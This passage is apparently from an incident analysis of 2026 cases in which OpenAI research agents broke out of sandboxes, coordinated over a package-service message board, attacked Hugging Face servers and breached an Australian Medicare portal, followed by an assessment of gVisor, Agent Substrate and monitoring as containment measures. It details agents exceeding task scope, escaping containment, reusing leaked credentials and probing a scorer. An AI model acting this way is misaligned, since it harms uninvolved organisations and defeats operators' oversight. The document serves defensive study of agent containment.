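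Many of the agents had little chance of succeeding honestly. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The agents set up a message board inside the package service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

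In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

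Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Starting from one server, they gained administrator-level access across several Kubernetes clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models.

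On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in while investigating an alert from the day before about its own research systems. In those systems, agents had read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys and taken control of a Kubernetes cluster. OpenAI later stopped all training and use of the model that had led the Hugging Face attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

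Most of the public evidence about which limits failed comes from OpenAI. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at the company and studied the agents' behaviour more than the infrastructure. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

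Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Medicare agent was researching public spending on medicines during a test run, a task unrelated to hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal. Like the agents in the ExploitGym test, it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

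OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, in an email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Hollingworth (2026) reported in September, in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

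OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It did not email Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. It sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The political consequences were larger than the known damage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government planned a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. The government did not release the review's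 findings, so the technical record is mostly OpenAI's own description.

### Which limits failed

| Kind of limit | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier to the host | Failed around two agents on 9 July, and around the package service in the separate attack of 19 July | No reported failure |
| Network rules | Stopped direct connections to the internet but not indirect ones through the package service | Unclear. The agent could reach the portal, and OpenAI may have intended it to use the web |
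| Handling of credentials | Agents shared one key to the package service, and used keys that Hugging Face's users had exposed online | No reported failure. The agent needed no account or password |
| Shared service | Failed. The package service gave agents a way to reach one another and the internet | No reported role |
| Scope of permitted actions | Failed. Agents attacked companies that had no part in the test | Failed. The agent went past the published statistics into internal files |

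In both cases the target also had flaws of its own, which its owner was better placed to fix than OpenAI was.

The shared service was the most important failure in the Hugging Face case. Agents had reached the internet through it on 26 May, and an internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and withdrew the shared key from new research workloads. It restarted its security tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

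In both incidents, the failure was in the scope of permitted actions. Some of the agents at Hugging Face recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the group went ahead. Others refused to take part. An operator cannot rely on such refusals, because the attack could continue with only some of the agents.

### What gVisor might have changed

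OpenAI is among gVisor's listed users, but its technical report does not mention gVisor or name the software that separated the agents' containers from their hosts before the incident, so the incident is not evidence that gVisor either worked or failed. Nobody has rerun either incident with gVisor or Agent Substrate, so every statement here about what either tool might have prevented is a judgement based on their published designs and OpenAI's account.

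gVisor's barrier is most relevant to the attack of 19 July, when agents used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of a container. gVisor would probably have made that step harder, since its security record lists most such flaws as ones it stopped. This judgement is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't report a test of this flaw against gVisor, and agents this capable might have found a flaw in gVisor instead.

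However, that container belonged to the package service, not an agent. If OpenAI had run only the agents in gVisor, this step would probably not have changed, because the service would still have shared the host's kernel. Operators should isolate the services that agents can reach as carefully as the agents themselves.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI doesn't identify the flaw that allowed this, so it's unclear whether gVisor would have stopped it. Even a perfect barrier would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because agents had reached the internet through the package service before either breakout.

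gVisor would probably not have protected Hugging Face's own machine either, had it surrounded the servers there. By OpenAI's account, the agents took over that machine with credentials and permissions they had found, and OpenAI mentions no kernel flaw at that step. gVisor does not decide what a valid credential allows.

The agents also took control of a customer's container at the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". Modal sells computing that runs on gVisor, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this container did. Either way, the agents could attack other companies from inside the container without breaking out to the host.

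### What Agent Substrate might have changed

Agent Substrate blocks any outgoing connection unless an egress policy allows it. OpenAI had a comparable rule that worked against direct connections. When one of the agents that had taken over its virtual machine tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. This supports Agent Substrate's choice to enforce network rules outside the sandbox, where they can survive a breakout.

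The agent then got out through the package service, which Agent Substrate would probably not have prevented. The operator would have had to approve the service so that agents could install packages, and the service made the outside connections itself. The published egress rules cover where an actor connects but not what an approved service does afterward. A service with a fixed collection of packages and no internet connection would probably have blocked this route, because it could not have forwarded requests outside. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from this research environment.

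The ban on direct contact between actors would probably have failed for the same reason. METR notes that the package service wasn't designed to keep its users apart, and that agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Giving each agent its own copy of the service would probably have prevented the message board, since no two agents would have shared a place to leave messages. But running a copy for each of the tens of thousands of agents in the test would have cost more.

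Credential injection might have helped at the start by keeping the shared key to the package service out of the agents' sandboxes. But the benefit would probably have been small, because agents regained access within days of OpenAI withdrawing that key. Injection also doesn't stop an agent from using keys it finds itself. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face keys in a public dataset and shared them with the others. To stop agents from using those keys, Agent Substrate's published controls would have had to block every route to Hugging Face.

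Agent Substrate gives each actor a separate identity, which would probably have been more useful to investigators. OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 message-board repositories and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Individual identities might have let them trace the first messages to particular agents in May. This assumes the package service would have recorded the identities and somebody would have checked them.

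A short list of approved websites that left out the portal would probably have prevented the Medicare agent's breach by blocking the connection. But the portal published the kind of statistics the agent was researching, so a reasonable operator might well have approved it. Agent Substrate's known rules would then probably have let the attack through, because they apply to whole servers. Even finer rules might not have stopped it, since the agent sent its instructions through the portal's public reporting interface.

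### Stopping an agent that exceeds its task

OpenAI has since required virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk and untrusted code and put two independent layers of network control around them. Agent Substrate can supply a microVM and one layer of network control, and an operator could add the second with the cluster's own firewall. OpenAI also monitors the models' reasoning and actions for signs that they are exceeding their task. Neither gVisor nor Agent Substrate has a published feature for such monitoring.

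OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also found that its production instructions and agent program could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the ExploitGym test. These are OpenAI's own judgements and experiments, and it had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The monitors may do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

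Staff also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, a security tool had already alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity, which they traced to agents using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

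That rule would probably have limited the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took hours to spread from one server to several clusters. It might have come too late for the Medicare portal. Information Age reports that the breach took place between about four and five in the morning. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the responders' own 30 minutes begin only after that. To stop an attack that short, an operator would probably need a control that checks a risky action before the agent carries it out.
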